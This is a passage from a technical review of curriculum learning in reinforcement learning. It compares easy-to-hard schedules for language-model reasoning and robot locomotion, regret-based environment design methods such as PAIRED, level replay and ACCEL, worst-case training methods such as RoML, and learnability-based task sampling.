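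The same thing happens in the ten-step example. If the mix contains only tasks of one, five and ten steps, the learner needs about 140 tries instead of 70, and about two thirds of them go on getting its first success on the ten-step task. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of various lengths. With a full range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. With only a few widely spaced lengths, they made no progress on the longer multiplications for long periods, and on some they never improved.

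So a schedule should help most when the training set has gaps in difficulty or few easy tasks, and it may add little when the mix of difficulties is already smooth. This may partly explain why Mordig and colleagues, whose training problems ran from one step to five with no gaps, found no consistent benefit from ordering.

### E2H Reasoner

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested several easy-to-hard schedules on language models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. Their method, E2H Reasoner, divides the training problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and keeps a harder level for testing only. In Blocksworld the four levels need plans of 1, 2, 4 and 6 moves, and the test level needs 8. In Countdown the levels have 2, 3, 4 and 5 numbers, and the test level has 6. For MATH they used the existing levels 1 to 4 for training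 and level 5 for testing. GSM8K (school word problems) and AQuA (algebra questions) have no difficulty labels, so the researchers had the untrained model answer each question 20 times and sorted the questions by error rate.

Every run had 1,600 GRPO updates and 12,800 samples in total. The schedules differed in how they divided these samples:

- *Balanced*: all four levels are equally likely throughout. This is uniform sampling over the levels.
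- *Sequential*: the model trains on one level at a time, from trivial to hard.
- *Cosine*: the odds of drawing the four levels start at 3 : 2 : 1 : 0 and move gradually to 0 : 1 : 2 : 3.
- *Gaussian*: a bell-shaped window slides from the trivial level to the hard one.

In the Gaussian schedule, the weight of level k (from 1 to 4) at update t out of T is

S(t, k) = exp( −(xₜ − (k − 1))² / 2σ² ),  with xₜ = 3(t/T)^β

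Here xₜ is the centre of the window, σ sets its width, and a β below 1 makes the window move fast at first and slowly later. With β = σ = 0.5, training starts with 88 per cent trivial problems and 12 per cent easy ones. A quarter of the way through, the mix is about half easy and half medium, with 1 per cent trivial problems. Training ends with 88 per cent hard problems.

The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen 1.5B solved at the two hardest levels of each benchmark. The Gaussian row shows results for the best of three settings of β and σ.

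| Training | Blocksworld, 6 moves | Blocksworld, 8 moves | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 6 numbers | MATH, level 4 | MATH, level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard level only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 38.2 | 20.6 |
| Balanced | 21.1 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 46.3 | 25.7 |
| Sequential | 5.8 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 25.6 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
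| Gaussian | 32.9 | 7.3 | 41.0 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 27.6 |

Blocksworld is the clearest case of sparse reward. The untrained model solved 4 per cent of the one-move problems and none of the others. Training on six-move problems, alone or together with four-move problems, left it at zero. Adding two-move problems raised its score on four-move problems to 15.5 per cent, and adding one-move problems as well raised it to 83.3 per cent. A one-move problem is a choice among four actions, so even a model that guesses gets some reward.

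The evidence for a particular order is weaker. The cosine schedule uses 3,200 samples from each level, the same as balanced training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of order. Cosine was slightly better on MATH, worse on Countdown and much worse on Blocksworld, where the model could no longer solve any six-move problems. The Gaussian schedule also changes how many problems come from each level. With β = σ = 0.5, the model trained on 1,628 trivial, 2,997 easy, 4,595 medium and 3,580 hard problems, so some of the schedule's advantage may come from training less on trivial problems rather than from the order.

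Parashar and colleagues conclude that easy tasks are important at the beginning but that the schedule must then phase them out, because the model otherwise overfits to them. It learns to give short, simple answers that earn reward on trivial problems but fail on longer ones. The most extreme case was LLaMA 3.2 3B, another small open model, which after sequential or cosine training solved every one-move Blocksworld problem and nothing longer. The best Gaussian schedule on Blocksworld was the one that moved on fastest (β = 0.25, σ = 0.75), in which the window passes the midpoint between trivial and hard after 100 updates. With this schedule, LLaMA solved 44.1 per cent of six-move problems, against 38.9 per cent with balanced training. The slowest Gaussian schedule did worse than balanced training on Blocksworld for all three models in the study.

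Dropping easy tasks completely can also hurt performance on them. After sequential training, Qwen 1.5B solved 57.7 per cent of two-number Countdown problems, compared with 96.1 per cent after balanced training, so it had lost or never fully learned a skill needed in the ten-step example.

The gains may be smaller than they appear, for several reasons. The researchers report the best of three Gaussian settings for each benchmark, while balanced training has no settings to choose from. On six-number Countdown, the three settings scored 19.2, 10.2 and 7.3 per cent, and balanced training scored 9.2. The results also seem noisy, because balanced training on eight-move Blocksworld scored 2.6 per cent in one comparison and 5.3 in another. The Gaussian schedule raised the average from 77.1 to 78.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 63.3 to 66.1 on AQuA. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Qwen 1.5B went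 from one correct answer to two.

One result goes against the sparse-reward argument. Qwen 2.5 3B, a larger model, solved only 1 per cent of six-move Blocksworld problems before training. After training on those problems alone, it solved 72.4 per cent of them and 48.3 per cent of eight-move problems, compared with 53.3 and 23.2 per cent under the best easy-to-hard schedule. However, the model trained only on six-move problems solved just half of the one-move problems. LLaMA also started at 1 per cent on six-move problems, but it learned nothing from training on them alone. A few early successes can evidently be enough to start learning, but the starting success rate doesn't predict whether a model will learn.

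Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training under certain conditions. Their theorem is less informative than that of Bu and colleagues, because it assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's final stage. The curriculum then needs fewer samples if all its stages together use less than m times as many as the final stage. In the paper's illustration, m is 1.8 and the whole curriculum uses up to 1.77 times as many samples as its final stage, so the guaranteed saving is less than 2 per cent.

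### Robots on rougher ground

Easy-to-hard training is common in work on walking robots. A robot's controller usually starts from random movements, so on difficult ground the robot falls over at once and the controller learns little. Difficulty is also easy to adjust in a simulator by making a step higher or a gap wider.

The usual method is a *threshold-based* curriculum. The simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel, all with the same policy, on terrain of various types and difficulties. Each copy moves to harder terrain of the same type when its performance passes a threshold, and to easier terrain when it does badly. As the policy improves, it therefore trains on a wider range of terrain.

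*PROOF* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to climb and jump over obstacles using a depth camera, has ten difficulty levels for each type of terrain. From the lowest level to the highest, climbs rise from 0.20 to 0.70 metres, gaps from 0.05 to 0.80 metres and stairs from 0.02 to 0.22 metres. A robot that crosses its terrain goes up a level, and one that makes too little progress goes down. A robot that solves the top level goes to a random one, which guards against forgetting by keeping some practice on every level. Even with these levels, the policy struggled to learn a proper trot when the robots started on obstacles and ordinary ground together, so the researchers first trained it on ordinary ground alone for 1,500 iterations.

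*TactileStep* (2026) uses a similar grid for a humanoid robot, with ten rows of difficulty and twenty columns of terrain. Within row r, counting from 0, the difficulty is (r + η)/10, where η is a random number between 0 and 1. Row 3 covers difficulties from 0.3 to 0.4 and row 4 covers 0.4 to 0.5, so there is no gap between rows. Its thresholds depend on how closely the robot follows its commanded walking speed. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) tracks recent success rates for each terrain type and level, and uses them to move some robots between levels.

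A curriculum can also widen things other than terrain. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that raise the maximum walking speed as training proceeds, and one that combines speed, randomised physical parameters and penalties for bad movement into a single ten-level scale. The paper criticises all these methods for relying on people to know in advance what is difficult and how well the robot should perform. Most also vary only one dimension, and it is not obvious whether a fast walk over low steps is harder than a slow one over high steps.

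*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) presents a curriculum method for natural-looking terrain, which has no height or width setting to increase. The method, TACL, trains an evaluator to score how difficult a path across the terrain is for the current policy, then uses the scores to choose new paths. This raised the success rate by 56.3 per cent compared with training without a curriculum. The robots also learned to climb platforms from various directions.

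These methods have produced controllers that work on real robots. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a walking controller trained this way. Simulated robots moved to harder or different terrain if they covered enough distance, and to easier terrain if they fell. The real robot then used the controller to travel long distances outside the simulator. TACL's policies also transferred to a real robot.

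The curriculum's contribution to the transfer is less clear. A review, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), attributes the transfer mainly to randomising the simulator's physics and to measuring the real robot's properties so that the simulator matches them. It lists automatic curriculum design among the techniques that make training easier. *PROOF* also varies the camera's position and delays its images by 0.05 seconds to imitate real hardware. A curriculum can help a policy learn a 0.70-metre climb in simulation, but the policy may still fail on a real climb if it was trained only on perfect camera images.

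## The case for the hardest tasks

A robot that crosses 95 per cent of its terrain and falls on the rest has a good average score, but it may be useless to someone who needs it to cross the other 5 per cent. People who want a robust learner therefore often argue that it should train on the tasks it does worst.

### Two policies and two tasks

Suppose an easy task makes up 95 per cent of the training mix and a hard one 5 per cent. The best possible return on each is 1.

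| Policy | Return, easy task | Return, hard task | Average return | Regret, easy task | Regret, hard task | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.695 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Training on the natural mix favours X, because the hard task has little effect on the average. Y's average return is 0.17 lower, but Y is never more than 0.4 below the best possible result.

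Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of tasks in deployment. If a third of them were hard, X and Y would have the same average, and if more were, Y would have the higher one. X is the better choice for someone who knows that the share will stay at 5 per cent and cares only about the average. The case for Y is strongest when nobody knows the future mix, or when a single bad failure would do great harm.

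*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects this choice to an old problem in decision theory, how to act when the probabilities are unknown. One rule treats all possibilities as equally likely, which corresponds to uniform sampling. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, and would choose Y here.

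### Why the lowest return is the wrong target

The most literal way to train where the learner does worst is to pick the tasks with the lowest return. Like the success-rate rule that picked task D earlier, this rule picks impossible tasks first. (With penalties it can be even worse than a waste of time, as shown below.)

Dennis and colleagues used mazes to test training on the hardest tasks. A second program, the adversary, placed the agent, the exit and the walls, and received a higher reward when the agent's return was lower. The adversary learned to build mazes with no route to the exit. The longest mazes the agent learned to solve were about as long as the longest solved by an agent trained on random mazes.

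Adding an impossible task to the table shows the problem. X and Y both return 0 on it, so their worst returns are equal and no longer reflect how X and Y differ on the original two tasks. Their worst regrets are still 0.8 and 0.4, because the best possible return on the new task is also 0.

Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return can also select one that does nothing. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a do-nothing policy returns 0 in both of two environments, while another policy returns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where the best available return is 0. The do-nothing policy has the better worst-case return, 0 against −1, but its worst-case regret is 100, compared with 1 for the other policy.

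The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary could push on the robot's joints with a tenth of the robot's own strength at first, and with all of it after 300 rounds of training. An adversary rewarded for low returns then made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for high regret kept the task feasible without anyone tuning its strength, and the resulting policy performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

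### A game between a teacher and a learner

Training on high-regret tasks can be described as a game for two players. The teacher picks a task x to make regret large, and the learner picks a policy π to make it small:

min over π of max over x of Regret(π, x)

The game is at an *equilibrium* when neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. If X and Y are the only policies, one equilibrium is for the teacher always to present the hard task and the learner to use Y. If the teacher switched to the easy task, the regret would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. If the learner switched to X, the regret would rise to 0.8.

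If we add a policy Z that returns 0 on the easy task and 0.7 on the hard one, its regrets are 1.0 and 0.3. If the teacher always presents the hard task, the learner's best reply is now Z. The teacher's best reply to Z is the easy task, and the learner's best reply to that is X. The teacher then goes back to the hard task, and the cycle repeats. In the mixed equilibrium, the teacher presents the hard task seven times out of eight, and the learner uses Y seven times out of eight and Z otherwise. The expected regret is then a little under 0.39 on both tasks.

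Real training can cycle in a similar way, since each player keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents does not always converge, and their guarantees apply only if training reaches an equilibrium.

One of these guarantees is that the learner's policy at equilibrium has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Another concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If one policy succeeds on every task where success is possible, then any policy that minimises worst-case regret does too. To prove this, let C be the gap between the worst successful return and the best failing one, and assume that returns differ by less than C among successes and by less than C among failures. The policy that succeeds wherever possible then has a regret below C on every task. A policy that fails on a solvable task has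 a regret of at least C there, so it can't minimise worst-case regret.

The assumption about returns is stricter than it looks. In a maze with a discount factor of 0.99 and a return of 0 for failure, a success after n steps returns 0.99ⁿ. Successes differ by less than C only if 0.99ⁿ stays above one half, so every successful run must take fewer than about 69 steps. Larger mazes would need a discount factor closer to 1 to keep the guarantee.

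### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues estimated the best possible return in 2020 with a second learner, the antagonist, in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the exit and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The learner and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
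4. The learner trains to reduce this number, while the antagonist and the adversary train to increase it.

An impossible maze gives both agents a return of 0, so the adversary gets no reward for building it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an antagonist that reaches an exit 20 steps away gets 0.82, and one that reaches an exit 60 steps away gets 0.55. If the learner fails in both mazes, the adversary gets more reward for the short one. It therefore has a reason to propose the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve, and must move to harder ones once the learner has mastered it. So a method that maximises regret can produce an easy-to-hard curriculum.

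In the experiments, the adversary began with short routes and few walls and increased both over time. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These were clear gains in 2020, although PAIRED agents still failed most trials.

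PAIRED's weakness is that it measures regret only as the difference in performance between two learners. The antagonist can be better at something incidental, and the adversary then earns reward for tasks that bring out this difference. Jiang found this in a car-racing simulator, where PAIRED often generated simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The adversary also has trouble learning because it receives a single reward after placing dozens of objects.

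### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritised level replay*, from 2021, does without a trained adversary. A random generator produces levels, and the program keeps those that seem most useful. At each step it either tries a new random level or replays a stored one. The chance of replaying stored level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_score(i) + ρ P_stale(i),  with P_score(i) ∝ (1 / rank(i))^(1/β)

Here rank 1 is the level with the highest score. P_stale favours levels the learner has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. Jiang used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. The exponent is then 10, so the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, and the top level accounts for about 70 per cent of replays until its score changes. Each replay updates the level's score, so a different level can quickly take the top rank.

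In the original version, the score was the average size of the critic's errors, regardless of whether an episode went better or worse than predicted. Jiang tested this version on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Compared with uniform sampling, it significantly reduced the gap between training and test returns on 7 games, and on 10 when combined with a method that alters the images during training.

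The robust version, also from 2021, scores levels with estimates of regret. The learner still plays new random levels to score them, but it updates its weights only on replayed levels. If it also trained on random levels, it would learn the best reply to a mix of random and high-regret levels, which is generally not the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Leaving random levels out of the updates therefore restores the guarantee of reaching that policy, provided that the regret scores are right and training reaches the equilibrium. In the car-racing simulator, this method selected the hardest of the random tracks, which looked more like tracks designed by people.

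Random generation is limited to the levels it happens to produce, so *ACCEL* (2022) also edits levels. It replays a high-regret level, trains the learner on it, makes a few small changes, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is still high. Repeated edits turned simple levels into complicated mazes, fields of lava and rough ground for a two-legged walker, without anyone having to specify what made a level hard. But the edits are still random, so the method relies on some of them happening to make a level more useful.

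These replay methods have generally done better than trained level generators such as PAIRED, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026).

### When the remaining regret can't be reduced

A learner in a T-shaped corridor has one chance to choose an arm, with no clue to which arm has the exit. If the exit is on the left, the best policy for that corridor goes left and gets a return of 1. The learner can only guess, so however long it trains, its regret is at least 0.5 in at least one of the two corridors, the one with the exit on the left or the one with the exit on the right.

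Suppose the learner's regret on ordinary mazes is 0.4 and could fall to 0 with training. A teacher that picks the tasks with the highest regret keeps presenting the corridors, so the learner gains nothing and never practises the mazes. This still satisfies minimax regret, because the worst regret is already as low as it can be. The theorem about success doesn't help either, since no single policy can succeed in both corridors.

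Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and propose a stricter objective. Once the learner has the smallest possible worst regret on the levels that limit it, it keeps its behaviour in those situations fixed and minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels. It then repeats this process on the levels still left. In the example, the learner would settle on guessing in the corridors and then learn the mazes. The resulting policy still has the smallest worst regret overall. In their experiments, ordinary minimax regret training stopped improving early, while the refined method kept learning.

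The refinement fixes the objective, but a program still has to identify which regret is irreducible. Regret that has stayed high for a long time may come from a hidden exit, or from a hard skill the learner hasn't mastered yet.

### When the estimates miss the hard levels

Another objection is that the usual stand-ins for regret tend to follow the success rate instead, as explained above, so a program can rate levels as the hardest when they are not.

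Mead and colleagues show why this matters with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk round the door and ignore the key. Occasionally the door blocks the only route, and the agent has to find the key first. These few mazes are the ones worth practising. An agent that has just begun to learn them will usually fail, so positive value loss scores them at or near zero, and Maximum Monte Carlo has no good run to base its score on.

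Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks at how far an episode fell from its most promising point. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.7 when the agent stands at the door with the key, and the agent then wanders off and fails. If the maze is deterministic, a better policy could repeat the same moves up to the door and get at least 0.7 from there (ignoring the discount). The regret is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. In general,

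Regret ≥ maxₜ [ γᵗ V(sₜ) + rewards so far ] − V(s₀)

where the rewards are discounted too. Positive value loss with λ = 1 would score this failed episode at 0.

The bound holds only if V is the true expected return, and learned critics make errors. A critic that overestimates the return can give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the learner has never solved. This brings back some of the original problem, because a solvable level that the learner rarely solves can easily go unsolved in a few attempts, as task C did earlier, and would then be discarded.

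They pair this estimate with a new level generator, DEGen, which builds each maze while the agent explores it. DEGen adds only the squares that have just come into view, so it gets a reward for each part of the maze rather than one reward for the whole maze, and gets none for walls the agent never sees. On ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen learned more slowly at first but finished about level with replay methods. On mazes with keys and doors, it beat every other method. Prioritised level replay did very badly on those mazes with the old estimates, but with the new one it was the best of the remaining methods.

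DEGen's lead grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide, though all the methods got worse as the mazes got bigger. But the comparison measures training by the learner's updates, not by time, and DEGen takes about four times as long to train as the replay methods, so the replay methods may still be the better choice for small mazes. DEGen also requires information about which part of the environment the agent is about to see, which is simple to get in a grid and much harder for a robot with a camera.

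Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, improve the estimate in another way. They point out that an agent's regret depends partly on how well it predicts the effects of its actions, which positive value loss leaves out. They train a network to predict the agent's next observation and add its average error, times a fixed weight, to the positive value loss. A level scores highly if the agent's returns exceed the critic's estimates or if the network predicts the observations there poorly.

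They also add a bonus, which they call co-learnability, for levels that seem to help with others. The bonus for a level trained in round k is the average fall in the estimated difficulty of the levels replayed in round k + 1, measured between rounds k and k + 1. Every level trained in the same round gets the same bonus, so it takes many rounds to tell a helpful level from one that was trained alongside it.

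TRACED uses ACCEL's procedure with these new scores. After 10,000 updates, its mean success rate on 12 unfamiliar mazes was 22 per cent higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used about 6 per cent more computing time. With those 10,000 updates, TRACED also matched or beat ACCEL's result after 20,000, taking 13.8 hours instead of 26.6. Both methods ran with half the usual number of parallel workers on the mazes, so ACCEL's scores may differ from its published ones.

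The gains in both papers are evidence that better scores select more useful levels. They are weaker evidence that the scores are closer to true regret, since a score could help the learner for other reasons. Prediction error, for example, increases with novelty as well as difficulty, and would stay high in an environment that is simply random.

### Training on the worst few per cent

Another group of methods also measures performance by return but considers more than the single worst task. These methods optimise the worst-case score, calculated here from returns rather than success rates. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses this score for meta-reinforcement learning, where the learner is not told which task it faces and has a few episodes to work it out. For example, the learner might control a simulated robot without knowing its body weight.

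The obvious way to train on the hardest tasks is to run a batch and learn only from the α per cent on which the learner does worst. In ordinary reinforcement learning, selecting the worst episodes distorts the updates when there is a critic, because a change in the policy also changes which episodes fall into the worst group. Greenberg and colleagues prove that selecting the worst *tasks* avoids this distortion, since the policy does not affect how often each task comes up. But with α = 5 the learner still discards 95 per cent of its experience. In their test on a simulated running robot with varying body mass, the procedure scored 38 on the worst 5 per cent of tasks, compared with 1,072 for the standard method.

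Their solution, RoML (Robust Meta Reinforcement Learning), generates more of the hard tasks in the first place. It uses the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events. With body mass as the example, the procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of body masses, at first from the original distribution.
2. Run the learner on all of them and train on every one.
3. Pick out the masses with the lowest returns, usually the worst 20 per cent of the batch.
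4. Refit the sampling distribution so that masses like these become more likely, correcting for the fact that the batch itself was not drawn from the original distribution.
5. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, but always take a fixed share (20 per cent in the robot experiments) from the original one.

If the learner gets low returns on heavy bodies, the training batches include more of them. If its returns on heavy bodies improve, the batches include fewer. This method doesn't require knowing the best possible return.

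RoML raised the score on the worst 5 per cent of tasks in all 18 comparisons with standard methods, in some cases by very little. The table shows five of them, where the standard method is VariBAD:

| Robot and what varies | Worst 5 per cent: VariBAD | Worst 5 per cent: RoML | Average: VariBAD | Average: RoML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, body mass | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
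| Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Cheetah, ten physical properties | 1,126 | 1,227 | 1,893 | 1,819 |
| Humanoid, body mass | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |

The average fell in most of the 18 cases but rose in 5, so training on hard tasks does not always lower average performance. RoML can also change what the learner does. In a small game where a short bridge gets slippery in the rain, the standard learner took the bridge and sometimes fell off, while the learners trained for the worst 1 per cent of cases walked the long way round.

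Greenberg and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy sampler with a naive one, which picks the worst 5 of the first 100 tasks and draws from them for the rest of training. On the cheetah with ten varying properties, the worst-case score dropped from 1,227 to 1,056, below the 1,126 for no over-sampling. The naive sampler scored below the standard method in three of four comparisons and level with it in the other. It picks its hard tasks based on the results of a learner that has barely started training, so the experiment is good evidence that the choice of hard tasks needs to be updated during training. It is weaker evidence on whether the cross-entropy method is the best way to update it.

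RoML's distributions typically have one peak, so it can't concentrate on both very light and very heavy bodies if both are hard. It also ranks tasks by return, so impossible tasks are still a problem. The averaging protects the learner from one or two of them, but if 5 per cent of all tasks were impossible and had the lowest returns, the worst 5 per cent would contain nothing else.

Some newer methods train a network to predict how badly the learner will do on a task, so that they can screen many candidates without running them. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fast and Robust* that screening too many candidates can leave the learner with hard tasks that are too alike. Picking 10 tasks from 20 candidates means training on the hardest half, while picking 10 from 640 means training on the hardest 1.6 per cent. They prove that, where difficulty has a single peak, the chosen tasks all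 crowd around it as the number of candidates grows. In one of their tests, an existing method collapsed when it had eight times as many candidates as places in the batch.

Their own method, PDTS (Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling), scores a whole batch at a time:

score of a batch = sum of predicted difficulties + γ × spread of the tasks

Here γ is a weight, not the discount factor, and the spread depends on the distances between tasks, for example in body mass and target speed. For each selection, PDTS samples one prediction from the predictor's plausible range, so tasks with uncertain predictions are sometimes chosen. The method works with 64 times as many candidate tasks as places. On the cheetah with varying body mass, PDTS scored 1,296 on the worst 5 per cent of tasks, compared with 1,197 for RoML and 1,118 for the standard method PEARL. On a simulated arm that pushes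 objects, PDTS reached uniform sampling's best average score 2.4 times faster. The method depends on the predictor, which needs tasks with similar descriptions to be similarly hard. This assumption fails for a maze where one extra wall closes off the exit.

### Widening the worst case in stages

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning also trains for bad conditions, but without over-sampling any tasks. The learner runs in an ordinary simulator, and the algorithm calculates its returns as if the simulator were slightly wrong in the most harmful way. The robustness budget, ε, limits how wrong the simulator is assumed to be, measured as a distance between its probabilities and the altered ones.

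A large budget makes the learner very pessimistic, which can stop it from learning. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained the one-legged hopper and tested it with 10 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. A learner with a large fixed budget got a return of 353, while one with no protection got 790.

They therefore start with a small budget and increase it as the learner copes. At each step,

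ε ← ε − η [ c β̄ + 2a (ε − ε_max) ]

where ε_max is the target budget, η and a are settings, and c depends only on the discount factor. The quantity β̄ estimates how much return the learner loses for each small increase in the budget. When the loss is small, the second term pulls ε up towards the target. When it is large, ε rises more slowly or falls. If β̄ never drops to zero, the budget settles at ε_max − cβ̄/2a, so the learner may never train at the full target.

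This is an easy-to-hard curriculum whose final goal is worst-case performance. The hopper's return in the same test was 963. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 per cent across four simulated robots and several kinds of disturbance. Each result comes from only five runs, and some of the differences are much smaller than the uncertainty. For example, the two-legged walker returned 1,085 (± about 165) with the staged budget and 1,048 (± about 436) with ordinary training.

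## The case for tasks of intermediate difficulty

A learner has no successes to learn from on a task it always fails, and no room to improve on a task it always solves. Two separate calculations based on this observation support favouring tasks in between, though they differ on how strongly to favour them.

### Chance of success times room to improve

Suppose that only success earns a reward and that the current policy succeeds with probability p. Each attempt then has probability p of giving the learner a success to learn from, and the success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. Rutherford and colleagues multiply the two to get the expected improvement, p(1 − p), which is the learnability defined earlier. They took the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues, who derived it in 2023 for two simple kinds of learner. For those learners, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest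 expected improvement at each training step. Florensa and colleagues had already proposed training on goals of intermediate difficulty in 2018.

A learner with a single weight θ is an easy case to check. Let its success rate be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. The slope of this curve is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

so raising θ by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the success rate at p = 0.5, but only about 0.005 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

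The formula covers only the effect of one learning step on the task being practised. If practice on a task with p = 0.05 would also help with a hundred other tasks, the score does not reflect that. The formula also gives a nearly mastered task the same score as a nearly hopeless one, which may be a drawback for someone who needs the learner to cope with the hardest tasks.

### Groups of attempts with mixed results

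GRPO provides a different argument, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate p | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
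| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With eight attempts per task, about two thirds of the groups are wasted when the success probability p is 0.05, because every attempt fails. But the chance of getting both successes and failures in a group changes little between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, so this argument favours a broad middle range of difficulty over tasks at exactly p = 0.5.

The size of the update also depends on p. Without rescaling, each right answer counts 1 − p and each wrong one −p. A share p of the answers are right and a share 1 − p are wrong, so both sides have a total weight of p(1 − p):

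update = p(1 − p) × (average push towards right answers − average push towards wrong answers)

GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the factor p(1 − p) in the update then becomes √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.05, the new factor is 44 per cent of its maximum and the old one is 19 per cent of its own, so the rescaling makes rare successes count for more. Mahrooghi and colleagues note that this factor does not determine the size of the update by itself, because the difference between the push from successes and the push from failures also matters and varies from problem to problem.

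Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prove a stronger result. Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Bae and colleagues measure what a model can learn from a problem by the distance between its starting policy and the best policy under this penalty. They state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/2β², which is largest at p = 0.5. The bound is false in general. Their exact formula for the distance is

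distance = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

With β = 1 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.120, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With a light penalty, the distance is largest for hard problems. At β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for p = 0.1 and 4.3 for p = 0.5. The bound is therefore no reason to aim for p = 0.5, but the two earlier calculations and the experiments below don't depend on it.

### Regret estimates that picked mastered levels

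In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the usual estimates of regret could be used to identify levels worth practising. They wrote a simulator, JaxNav, in which a wheeled robot navigates by laser scanner across an 11-by-11-metre map full of walls. They trained policies with prioritised level replay and ran the best one on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate, and ran the policy on them again to compare the scores.

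Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the robot could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to mastered levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is errors in the critic, which predicts returns poorly because the robot sees only part of the map.

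As a result, the methods had filled their stores with levels of little use. The table shows averages over training, including those for *Sampling For Learnability*, the method Rutherford and colleagues proposed instead.

| Method and score | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Level replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
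| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

If every level in the first row had a success rate of 0.85, the mean learnability would be 0.13. A mean of 0.01 implies that the robot always solved most of these levels and always failed nearly all of the rest.

### Sampling For Learnability

The method repeats three steps, here with its default settings:

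1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each of them without updating it.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest values.
3. Make 50 updates, each on 256 levels, half of them from the store and half new random ones.

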